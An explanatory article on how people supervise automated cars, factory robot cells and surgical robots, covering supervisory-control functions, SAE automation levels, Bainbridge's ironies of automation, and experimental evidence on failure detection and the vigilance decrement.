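# Human supervision of self-driving cars, factory robots and surgical robots, and the difficulty of monitoring passively

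## What supervising an autonomous machine involves

In supervised autonomy, a machine performs a task by itself while a person remains responsible for overseeing it and intervening when it fails. Chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits have worked this way for decades. The same arrangement now exists on public roads, on factory floors and in some operating theatres.

A driver on a motorway switches on a hands-free assistance feature, which steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver is still responsible for whatever the car does. In a factory, one operator looks after several robot cells, fenced areas where robots weld or pack without anyone at the controls, and goes to any cell that stops working or makes bad parts. In an operating theatre, a surgeon approves a plan for cutting a bone, then holds down a pedal while a robot makes the cut. Releasing the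 pedal stops the cutter.

### Five functions

Engineers call this work supervisory control, in which a computer does the moment-to-moment controlling while a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with a boss and a staff. The boss gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the boss receives a summary of the results. The book came out of a two-day workshop of nine specialists, which Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired in 1983. In it, he divides the supervisor's job into five functions.

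Planning is deciding what the computer should control and when to shut it down. Instructing, called "teaching" in some versions of the list, is putting that plan into the computer. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to check whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments. Intervening is interrupting the automatic control to start a different task or deal with an emergency. Learning is using the experience to plan better next time. A later version of the list, published by HFES, the American professional society for human factors, adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening.

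All three people in the examples perform all five, though in very different proportions.

| Function | Driver with hands-free assistance | Operator of several robot cells | Surgeon with a pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chooses the route and judges whether the road suits the feature | Decides which cell runs which job | Decides where and how deep to cut |
| Instruct | Sets a speed and a following distance | Loads a program and its limits | Approves the plan and checks that it lines up with the patient's anatomy |
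| Monitor | Watches the road and the car throughout | Checks the cells in turn | Watches the cutter throughout |
| Intervene | Steers or brakes | Clears a jam, stops or restarts a cell | Lifts the foot, and finishes by hand if need be |
| Learn | Finds out which bends or roadworks the feature handles badly | Finds out which parts cause jams | Changes the next plan |

A surgeon exercises most of their judgement before the robot moves, whereas a driver spends a few seconds planning and instructing the car and then hours monitoring it. The factory operator is closest to what the workshop had in mind. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that one supervisor may serve many machines and so cannot follow everything at once, and they describe the supervisor's behaviour as intermittent rather than continuous. That description fits a motorway driver badly, because a driver who only looks up every so often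 is failing at the job.

### Who watches, who responds, who is the fallback

How closely a driver must watch the road depends on the type of automated feature. Features are usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. People often read the scale as a ranking of how clever cars are, but it is easier to use as a guide to how three jobs are divided between driver and car: watching the road, responding to what happens there, and acting as the fallback when the automation can no longer handle the situation.

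| Level | What the automation does | Who watches the road | Who responds to hazards | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help at most | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, under defined conditions | System | System | Driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
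| 4 | All the driving, under defined conditions | System | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | System | System | System |

The big change in the driver's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a leaflet from an American public education campaign, explains that up to Level 2 you are driving even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, while from Level 3 upward you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, labels the lower levels "you drive, you monitor" and the top ones "system drives, you ride".

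Level 3 is the awkward level because the driver need not watch but must still be reachable. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an older edition of the standard, compares this receptiveness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. If a steering rod breaks and the car lurches to the left, the driver should feel it and act even without an alert, but the driver is not expected to notice the glass dropping out of a side mirror. When the system issues a request to intervene, it must normally be able to keep driving for at least several seconds while the driver takes over.

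*Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of driver attention from the psychology department at Tufts University, groups Levels 1 to 3 together as partially automated driving and describes the driver as monitoring in all of them, although its own table assigns the monitoring at Level 3 to the system. If specialists can make this mistake, car buyers may well make it too.

A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 1 on one stretch of road and Level 2 on the next. The levels describe the roles that designers expect the person and the car to play. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label therefore means that the driver is responsible for watching the road. It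 is not evidence that people can do so, and SAE International states that the document is not a safety standard.

There is reason to doubt that drivers can keep watching the road when the car drives itself. In an ordinary car, the driver steers almost constantly, and steering requires looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car drifts, and noticing and correcting the drift brings their eyes back to the road. A Level 2 feature takes over the steering and the pedals. The driver still has to watch, but watching no longer leads to any action, and a long look away almost never has a consequence that draws their attention back.

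How rarely the driver has anything to do is visible in a 2019 analysis that *Underload on the Road* cites, of one partially automated vehicle on real roads: the driver had to interact with it only once every 150 to 250 miles. At a steady 65 miles an hour, that is once in about two and a quarter to almost four hours. It is one old figure for one vehicle and current cars will differ, but a better system makes the gap longer. (Constant supervision does not have to mean an unbroken stare. SAE International's 2018 edition allows that ordinary drivers look away briefly to tune a radio and still monitor the road well enough. The trouble is that in an ordinary car the steering puts a limit on "briefly".)

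### Four supervisory roles

The word "supervisor" covers at least four jobs, and a person can do well in one of them while being hopeless in another.

A Level 2 driver monitors the car continuously. If the driver misses a failure, it goes unnoticed unless a separate safety device happens to catch it. A Level 3 driver is on call, free to attend to something else as long as a request to take over gets through. A factory operator whose cells stop and sound an alarm when they jam is also on call. Someone on call does not need to detect the fault, but has to work out what is happening without having watched it develop, when the time to respond is already running out.

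A remote assistant usually works in an office and helps vehicles that have no driver. According to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group (AVSC, 2023), a driverless vehicle that meets circumstances it wasn't designed for brings itself to a safe state, typically a stop, and can then request help. The assistant offers guidance or suggestions, such as a way round an obstruction, but doesn't directly control the vehicle. The British standards body's definition of remote assistance excludes driving, acting as the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention (BSI, 2023). Somebody who steers the vehicle over a video link is a remote driver, a separate job with different demands. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization added terms for remote support to their standards only in 2021, in a joint revision, according to SAE International's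 *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

In principle, then, a slow or distracted remote assistant can do no worse than strand a passenger, but only if the vehicle can keep itself safe and the advice is sound. The industry evidently does not regard the job as trivial. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published voluntary guidance on training remote assistants, which includes recurrent and remedial training, performance measurement, interface design and operator well-being. The announcement included no data on how well assistants perform now.

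The surgeon approves a plan, then watches continuously as the robot cuts and can stop it with a simple pedal. The most important supervision happens before the cut, when the surgeon has time to think and can ask colleagues. If the plan contains a mistake, the robot will carry it out smoothly because it is doing what the surgeon approved. Surgical robots vary considerably in how much they do by themselves, and some do nothing without a surgeon's hands on the controls. Stopping is a better option for the surgeon than for the driver, because a stationary cutter usually gives the surgeon time, while a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

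### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of what goes wrong in such jobs. The five-page paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, ran no experiment for it and relied on other people's studies, so its value depends on the strength of its argument.

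Designers of automatic systems regard the human operator as unreliable and want to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. Bainbridge points out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble, though she concedes that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. More importantly, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that never had to make sense as a job. The operator's two main tasks are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

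Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the process more like a novice. If it starts to oscillate, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are the cause. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

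Supervision also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is a general understanding of how the plant behaves, which operators gain by controlling it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, whom a later generation could not replace. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

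Bainbridge thought that operators could not check an automatic system well. Citing wartime and post-war research on watchkeeping, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the checking, and then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the fault can no longer be controlled. If the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is unclear what standard the person should use to check them.

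She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators don't get the practice at work that frequent alarms provide.

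*Underload on the Road* summarises studies in which detection dropped mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levelled off. That decline is serious, but it does not make watching beyond half an hour "impossible". The argument also does not show that automation makes things worse overall. Bainbridge cites work in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She claims only that automating a task does not necessarily remove its difficulties, which seems right to the extent that the person really is the last line of defence.

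She also had a rule for when a person should be the fallback. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut down automatically. If the process can run safely on its own for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Level 2 driving is hard to reconcile with the last part of this rule, because the fallback is a person who may have had nothing to do for hours. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it would reach a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in less than three and a half seconds.

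### The passive-controller problem

Together, these difficulties make up the passive-controller problem. A person who is nominally in control but only watches may notice failures later and take over less well than someone who has been controlling the machine all along. Researchers mostly call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The loop is the cycle of observing, acting and observing the effect. People are out of the loop when they no longer take part in control and so lack current knowledge of what the machine and its surroundings are doing.

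Supervising an autonomous machine has five parts. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong, which is harder when the machine gives no sign of it. Attention is continuing to watch through long stretches when nothing happens. Reliance is trusting the machine about as much as its performance justifies. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of its actual record, and they mention a study in which fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer despite clear evidence that they could do it faster and better themselves. Takeover is regaining control before the harm occurs. Skill is still being able to do the task properly once in control.

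Detection and takeover last seconds or minutes, attention declines over a drive or a shift, and reliance and skill can change over months of use. A fix for one part of supervision can leave the others unchanged, as a louder alarm does not restore lost manual skill. It can also make another part worse. Bainbridge, for example, advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it.

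## Why watching differs from controlling

A driver who watches a car steer itself sees the same road as one who steers, and has more attention to spare because there is less to do, so it isn't obvious that the driver who steers should notice a fault sooner. The first tests of this, mostly with aircraft controls, gave contradictory results. Young (1969) found that people who watched a system took two to five times as long to notice a sudden change in it as people who were controlling it. A few years later, Ephrath found the reverse in simulated landings. Wickens and Kessel (1977) set out to explain the disagreement in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*.

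### The tracking experiments

Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, of the University of Illinois, tested five students from a flight-training course on a task in which a cursor followed a wandering target on a small screen. In manual mode, the student moved the cursor with a hand stick while a random disturbance also pushed it. In autopilot mode, the student watched a simulated autopilot move the cursor. The researchers tuned the autopilot for each student so that it tracked the target about as well as that student did by hand.

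The fault was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to the stick. In engineers' notation, the response was (1 − a)/s + a/s². In the first term the stick's position sets the cursor's speed, and in the second it sets the cursor's acceleration. When the fault occurred, a jumped from 0.3 to 0.9. Before the jump, holding the stick to one side mostly moved the cursor at a steady speed. Afterwards the cursor kept speeding up, and the student had to push the other way to stop it.

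Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't, the system went back to normal after six seconds. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures. After two days of practice, the students were tested for three days, and each faced 30 failures in each of six conditions. They did each of the two modes alone, with an easy extra tracking task for the other hand, and with a hard one.

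All five students responded faster when they were controlling. Without the extra task, however, each of them caught more failures within the six seconds when watching, with an average of 69% against 48% when controlling. They also raised slightly more false alarms when watching (in 14% of the six-second intervals without a failure, against 12%). Wickens and Kessel, whose accuracy measure takes both into account, describe manual detection as considerably faster and only slightly less accurate, which is generous to manual control. The first experiment is evidence that people in control notice failures quickly, but not that they miss fewer of them.

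In the first experiment, the same students both controlled and watched, so what they learned by controlling the system could have helped them when they watched it. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore repeated the experiment with separate groups, 18 men in all. One group controlled for three days and then watched for three, the second did the reverse, and the third watched throughout. This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the watchers. On a score combining speed and accuracy, their lead was roughly five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did no worse than before, so the lead grew because the controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suspect that the students in the first experiment, who kept switching modes, relied on the visual cues they used for watching even when controlling, and neglected cues that only controlling provides.

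The order of training mattered too. Men who had controlled first became better watchers than men with no earlier training, and the group that watched throughout gained nothing from its first three days. Watching first gave later controllers a small head start, which disappeared by their second day of testing. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), the journal version, reports transfer only from controlling to watching. This somewhat supports the worry Bainbridge reported about losing operators with manual experience, although the groups had six men each and practised for days, not years.

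### Cues from one's own movements

To notice a failure, a person has to compare what the system is doing with what it normally does. A watcher learns what the system is doing only from the screen. Someone in control also has proprioception, the sense of where one's own body is and how it is moving. When the cursor starts to behave differently, the controller begins to compensate, and their hand is soon moving in an unfamiliar way. Wickens and Kessel argue that this unfamiliar movement is what reveals the failure.

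Their recordings fit this account. The students' stick movements became faster after a failure, before they pulled the trigger. They tended to respond sooner on trials with faster movements, though the relationship was modest. In manual mode, detections also came quickly during the first second or so and then more slowly, as if an early source of information had disappeared. In autopilot mode, they were spread more evenly over time. Compensation can also explain the failures that controllers missed. A controller who adjusts well removes the error from the screen and soon gets used to the new way of moving. The autopilot did not adjust, so its errors stayed visible.

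On a simple version of the account, controllers should lose their advantage if they can't feel the stick push back. Kessel and Wickens tested this with two joysticks, one with 520 grams of resistance and one with none. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research, reports that the students detected failures just as well with the free-moving stick, so force against the hand was evidently not the crucial cue. The broader idea still holds, because people moving a free stick can still sense their hand's position and speed, and they still know what they were trying to make the cursor do. Controllers can also nudge the system to see how it responds, which watchers cannot do.

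A later experiment by the same pair, also in Gawron's review, provides better support. Mental arithmetic made people who were watching worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. For people in control, the tracking task interfered instead. If controllers had simply been looking harder at the same screen, the same distractions would probably have hurt both groups.

(Small samples do complicate this literature. In an early conference version of the first experiment, with three subjects, Wickens and Kessel had concluded that the advantage of controlling grew as the extra task got harder. With five subjects they found no such pattern.)

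### Pilots who did better by watching

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, used a more realistic task and got the opposite result. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. The autopilot flew the whole aircraft on some approaches, while on others the pilot controlled its sideways movement, its vertical movement, or both. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected axis than when they were controlling it themselves. According to Gawron, they missed failures only on axes under manual control.

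Extra workload alone cannot explain the result. A pilot flying by instruments in gusty wind is busier than a student tracking a dot, and Ephrath and Curry found that workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored. But they also separated the effect of workload from the effect of being in control, and being in control mattered more.

Wickens and Kessel point to the kind of failure used in Ephrath's landing experiments, which gradually pushed the aircraft off its path without changing how it responded to its controls. To a pilot flying by hand, correcting for that push feels much like correcting for wind, so the feel of the controls gives no useful clue. Each correction also reduces the deviation shown on the instruments. The autopilot did not adapt to the failure, so a pilot watching it could see the deviation grow.

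To reconcile the published results, William Rouse (1981, quoted by Gawron) conjectured that controlling a system helps a person detect a failure if it provides cues that directly reveal the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from looking for failures. Because Rouse fitted this explanation to results that were already published, it was bound to agree with them, but it also makes predictions about new cases.

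van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, provide something close to a test. Twenty professional pilots, nearly all of them airline captains or first officers, flew a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft, once by hand and once on autopilot for each of two problems. In the first, the left engine lost power over a minute, and a gauge showed the drop. On average the pilots noticed after 20.4 seconds on autopilot and 20.8 seconds by hand, effectively a tie. On autopilot, 13 of them spotted it on the gauge; by hand, only seven did, and the other 13 noticed the aircraft's own motion. Each mode had its own source of information and neither was better.

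The second problem was ice, which slowly pitched the nose up and did not show on any gauge. Pilots flying by hand noticed it after 70 seconds and those on autopilot after 78, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot and two flying by hand noticed only when the aircraft began to stall. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the two flying by hand had been correcting for the ice without realising it. Both results are roughly what Rouse's rule predicts, though the advantage for controlling was modest even where it should have been clearest.

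The same experiment suggests an option between flying and watching, which is to keep hands on the controls while the autopilot flies. The control column in this simulator moved whenever the autopilot made an adjustment. During the automated icing flight, two of the thirteen pilots who kept their hands on the column failed to notice the ice before the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off. Those who held the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so more careful pilots may have been more likely to hold on. An inexpensive follow-up could assign pilots to hold the column or keep their hands off.

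### A machine that silently stops acting

How well a person monitors a machine also depends on how it fails. People easily notice when a car swerves, but a car that stops steering on a straight road looks normal until the road bends.

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) compared two kinds of autopilot failure in a Boeing 707 simulator. Eighteen airline pilots flew 39 recorded approaches each. On some approaches the autopilot stopped working in one axis, a "passive" failure. On others it began to tilt the aircraft slowly, at a quarter of a degree per second. These failures happened no higher than 450 feet above the ground. The pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures, or 18%, and five of 216 slow tilts, or about 2%.

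Vreuls and colleagues also varied the warnings. At the lowest level, the pilots had only their ordinary instruments, with small flags that mark some faults in them. The next level added a general caution light, and the highest added a panel that showed what the problem was.

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Slow drifts missed | Average response to passive failures | Average response to slow drifts |
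|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flags only | 21 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 15.7 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| With caution light | 16 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 14.3 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| With caution light and named problem | 2 of 72 | 1 of 72 | 8.4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Without the extra warnings, the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet between a passive failure and the pilot's response, against 68 feet for a drift. The caution light helped surprisingly little. It told pilots that something was wrong, and they still had to find out what, from instruments that looked much as they should. Naming the problem almost closed the gap. (The warning system in the simulator took five seconds to recognise a control failure, which accounts for most of the response time in the bottom row.)

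As the report warns, these experienced pilots must have realised after a few approaches that something would go wrong on every one. Even though they were looking for failures, they missed 29% of the passive failures when they had only the basic instruments. People who expect nothing to happen are unlikely to do better.

The study also gives some support to Ephrath and Curry. When the autopilot failed on one axis, pilots had to fly that axis by hand, and in some of those approaches an instrument fault followed. Pilots were worse at catching instrument faults then than when the autopilot was flying everything. Partial manual control can add to a person's work without giving them better information.

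### Situation awareness

All of these experiments measure whether someone noticed a failure. A supervisor also has to understand the failure and decide what to do, which depends on knowing what was going on beforehand. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next.

A person can read a machine's display correctly without understanding what the machine will do. A presentation by SA Technologies, engineer Mica Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they could have read the number on the display correctly and still misunderstood what the aircraft was about to do. The presentation divides the out-of-the-loop problem into two parts,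 detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) compared five levels of control over navigation decisions. At the first level, participants decided unaided. At the second, they received advice from an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. At the third, the system acted if the participant agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant objected. At the fifth, it decided alone. When the system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves.

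Decisions after the failure were slow where situation awareness had been low. People who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well, even though they had taken in the basic facts about as well as everyone else. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including fading attention and too much trust in the system, and concluded that the most likely was the change from active to passive processing of information. Choosing a route requires people to work out how the facts bear on the choice. When a program chooses for them, they can skip that step, and they discover the gap in their understanding when the program fails.

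Intermediate levels of automation did less damage, which suggests that automation need not be all or nothing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined such levels as a way to keep the operator involved in a task where the situation kept changing. However, a person who only clicks "agree" may not be thinking much harder than one who watches.

Air traffic controllers, whose work is mostly judgement, would mainly monitor under a proposal called Free Flight, which would make pilots responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had controllers handle the same simulated traffic under active control and under passive monitoring, at moderate and high density. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an online summary of the study, reports that passive monitoring and heavy traffic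 each made performance worse. The cues that Wickens and Kessel described cannot explain the effect of monitoring here, because controllers have no stick whose feel could reveal a fault. Endsley and Kiris's explanation could account for it, since controllers who issue the instructions have to think through where each aircraft is going.

### From the laboratory to cars and robots

The tracking students met a failure about every half-minute, and the pilots in the 707 simulator met one on every approach. A driver using a good assistance feature may go hours without one. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about how detection declines over a long uneventful stretch, or how people's checking changes once they trust a machine. Frequent failures also make the results harder to dismiss, because the watchers who did badly had plenty of practice and good reason to stay alert.

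The type of failure is a bigger obstacle to applying the tracking experiments to cars. Some car failures do resemble the tracking task. If the road turns icy, a driver who is steering may feel the car respond differently, while one whose car is steering itself may get no such cue. Van den Eijkel and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Desmond, Hancock and Monette that found an advantage for active control in a driving task. But a common worry about an automated car is that it will fail to recognise something in its path, and then the steering feels normal until the collision. The driver can detect that failure only by looking at the road and understanding what is on it. Manual steering may still help by forcing the driver to look, but the tracking experiments did not test that, because their participants had only one small screen to watch and nothing else to do.

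A surgeon who holds down a pedal while a robot cuts bone is physically involved in the cut, but the pedal carries no information about the bone, so by Rouse's rule it should do little to help the surgeon notice a bad cut. A factory operator with several robot cells is often looking elsewhere when one of them fails, which is closer to the dead autopilot than to the tracking task. If a robot stops applying glue without an alarm and the line keeps moving, somebody has to notice that the glue is missing.

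None of the tracking experiments required anyone to recover from the failure, either. The student pulled a trigger and the computer corrected the system. A driver has to regain control of the car, and one who notices a failure a second late has a second less to do so.

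## How attention changes over a long uneventful run

The people in the tracking and flight experiments never had to wait long for a failure, but most supervisors do. In the years of wartime radar, the British scientist Norman Mackworth studied how waiting affects people who have to notice something small and rare.

In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, each observer spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. About a dozen times in each half-hour the pointer took a double step, and the observer had to respond. Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, and between 26% and 28% in each of the three that followed.

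This fall in detection as time spent watching grows is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, with misses rising by about ten percentage points in the second half-hour and only about two more over the next full hour. Observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. Mackworth meant more by vigilance than staying awake. He defined it as "a psychological readiness to perceive and respond", according to Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, a review of how researchers have applied his ideas to driving.

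### Hazards the car cannot detect

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) describes a driving-simulator study in which 22 participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also responded more slowly as the drive went on, and rated the task as demanding and stressful.

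The same researchers ran a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students aged about 20. The simulated car held its lane at 60 miles an hour on a straight country road in fog. It passed another car stopped at a junction every two or four seconds, depending on the group. About one in nineteen of the stopped cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The automation could not detect these, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second.

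Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that drivers' accuracy in detecting hazards fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was close to 88%, so fresh drivers already missed about one hazard in eight. Detection dropped between the first and second ten minutes, with no reliable change after that.

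These percentages are not a reliable guide to motorway driving, because a dangerous car appeared every 38 to 75 seconds, while a real driver may wait hours for a hazard that the automation cannot handle. Real hazards also tend to stay in view for longer than a third of a second. The follow-up had no group that drove manually, so it cannot show how much of the decline was due to automation and how much to 40 minutes of looking for badly parked cars in fog.

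In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with the Level 2 system on. They timed the drivers' responses to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined over time, and it declined more with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to the design of the in-car interfaces.

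This is better evidence that automation has an effect beyond ordinary tiredness at the wheel. But response times to a test signal are only an indirect measure of how well drivers respond to real hazards. A driver who is slow to answer the signal may still see a lorry stopped ahead, and a prompt answer doesn't mean the driver will judge the lorry correctly.

Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* describes an early flight simulation study in which people were more likely to catch an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

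### Seeing less, or responding less readily

Someone who misses more hazards late in a drive may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless objects, or may see as well as before but want more evidence before responding. Counting misses alone cannot separate these possibilities, but also counting false alarms (responses to harmless objects) can help.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, uses two rates. The hit rate H is the share of real hazards that the person responds to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless objects that they respond to. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns each rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Two measures follow:

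d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, written d', measures how well a person tells hazards from harmless objects. The threshold for responding is written c. When c is zero, the person is as likely to miss a hazard as to respond to a harmless object. As c rises, they need stronger evidence before they respond.

Suppose a driver first responds to 90% of hazards and 5% of harmless objects, but an hour later responds to only 70% of hazards. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways this could happen.

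| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 0.70 | 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Later, with as many false alarms as before | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, the driver misses three times as many hazards as at the start, almost entirely because the threshold has changed, while d' is nearly the same. In the bottom row, the driver misses as many hazards as in the middle row, but d' has clearly fallen, meaning the driver is worse at telling hazards from non-hazards.

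In the follow-up simulator study, the rates of correct detections and false alarms both fell. That raises c by definition, so the participants as a group had become less ready to press the button. This higher threshold explains some of the decline in correct detections, but the participants may also have lost sensitivity.

The experiment's design may have made participants more reluctant to call a car dangerous. During a four-minute practice drive, one in ten stopped cars was dangerous, and participants learned after each car whether they had been right. In the main drive, only about one in nineteen was dangerous and the feedback stopped. Someone who had learned to expect one hazard in every ten cars would reasonably become more reluctant to report one after meeting far fewer. This change would appear early in the drive, which is when detection fell. This explanation is less alarming than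 failing attention, but it is probably incomplete, since reactions had also slowed in the 2018 study.

The right remedy depends on why the driver didn't brake. Rest might restore lost sensitivity, but a driver whose threshold for responding has risen because hazards almost never happen may need a reason to expect one. The response times in the on-road study cannot show which problem its drivers had, because lower sensitivity and a higher threshold can both slow a person's response.

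### Too little to do, or too much effort

Researchers also disagree about why attention declines at all. On the underload account, watching a machine that works is so undemanding that people disengage. Their thoughts turn to something else, which psychologists call mind-wandering, or they develop passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from monotony and having little to do. (Active fatigue is the tiredness that comes from heavy demands, such as driving through dense traffic in bad weather.)

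According to the overload account, sustained watching is hard work. It uses up mental resources faster than the person can replenish them, and performance falls as they run down. The two accounts imply opposite effects of giving drivers something relevant to do, which should help if they have too little to do but make things worse if watching exhausts them.

Evidence for underload comes mostly from drivers' answers to questionnaires. *Underload on the Road* describes a 2012 experiment by Neubauer and colleagues in which drivers' engagement fell over the drive, and fell more among those who used automation. In a 2008 study by Saxby and colleagues, drivers rated their workload lower after automated driving than after manual driving. In another study, drivers reported more mind-wandering after automated driving. However, people may not remember accurately what they were thinking about twenty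 minutes earlier.

The 60-driver study, which varied how much participants had to do, supports the overload account. Some participants saw stopped cars twice as often as others. For some, the cars alternated predictably between the left and right of the road, while for others the side was random. The busier groups did worse, both when cars appeared more often and when their position was unpredictable. If boredom were the problem, these groups should have done better.

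That result counts against underload as an explanation of this experiment. It is much weaker evidence about driving on an empty motorway, because even the quiet groups had to judge 15 cars a minute. Performance may well be best at a moderate level of demand, in which case a motorway driver could do worse because of having too little to do, even though the participants in the fog struggled because they had too much.

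A separate experiment weakens the case for mind-wandering as the main cause. Smith, Helton and colleagues (2021) had people repeat a vigilance task on a second day (*Performance, Hemodynamics, and Stress in a Two-Day Vigilance Task*). Practice seemed to improve overall performance and reduce stress, but performance still declined within each session, and engagement dropped. If mind-wandering caused the decline, we would expect less engaged people to do worse, not better. Smith and colleagues conclude that their results across the two sessions do not support the mind-wandering theory.

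How tired people feel also does not always match how well they respond. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues tested 56 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a Level 3 car. Each took two rides of about half an hour. On one, they watched a tablet that showed a new letter every 10 to 15 seconds and touched it whenever a lower-case "p" appeared. On the other, they answered quiz questions. After 25 minutes, the car signalled them to take over because of either an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

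People reported feeling sleepier with the letter task, and their eyelids were closed for more of the time, but the quiz had neither effect. Still, the researchers found no significant difference between the tasks in how fast or how well people took over. With the accident ahead, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. With the sensor failure, the averages were 2.47 and 2.31 seconds.

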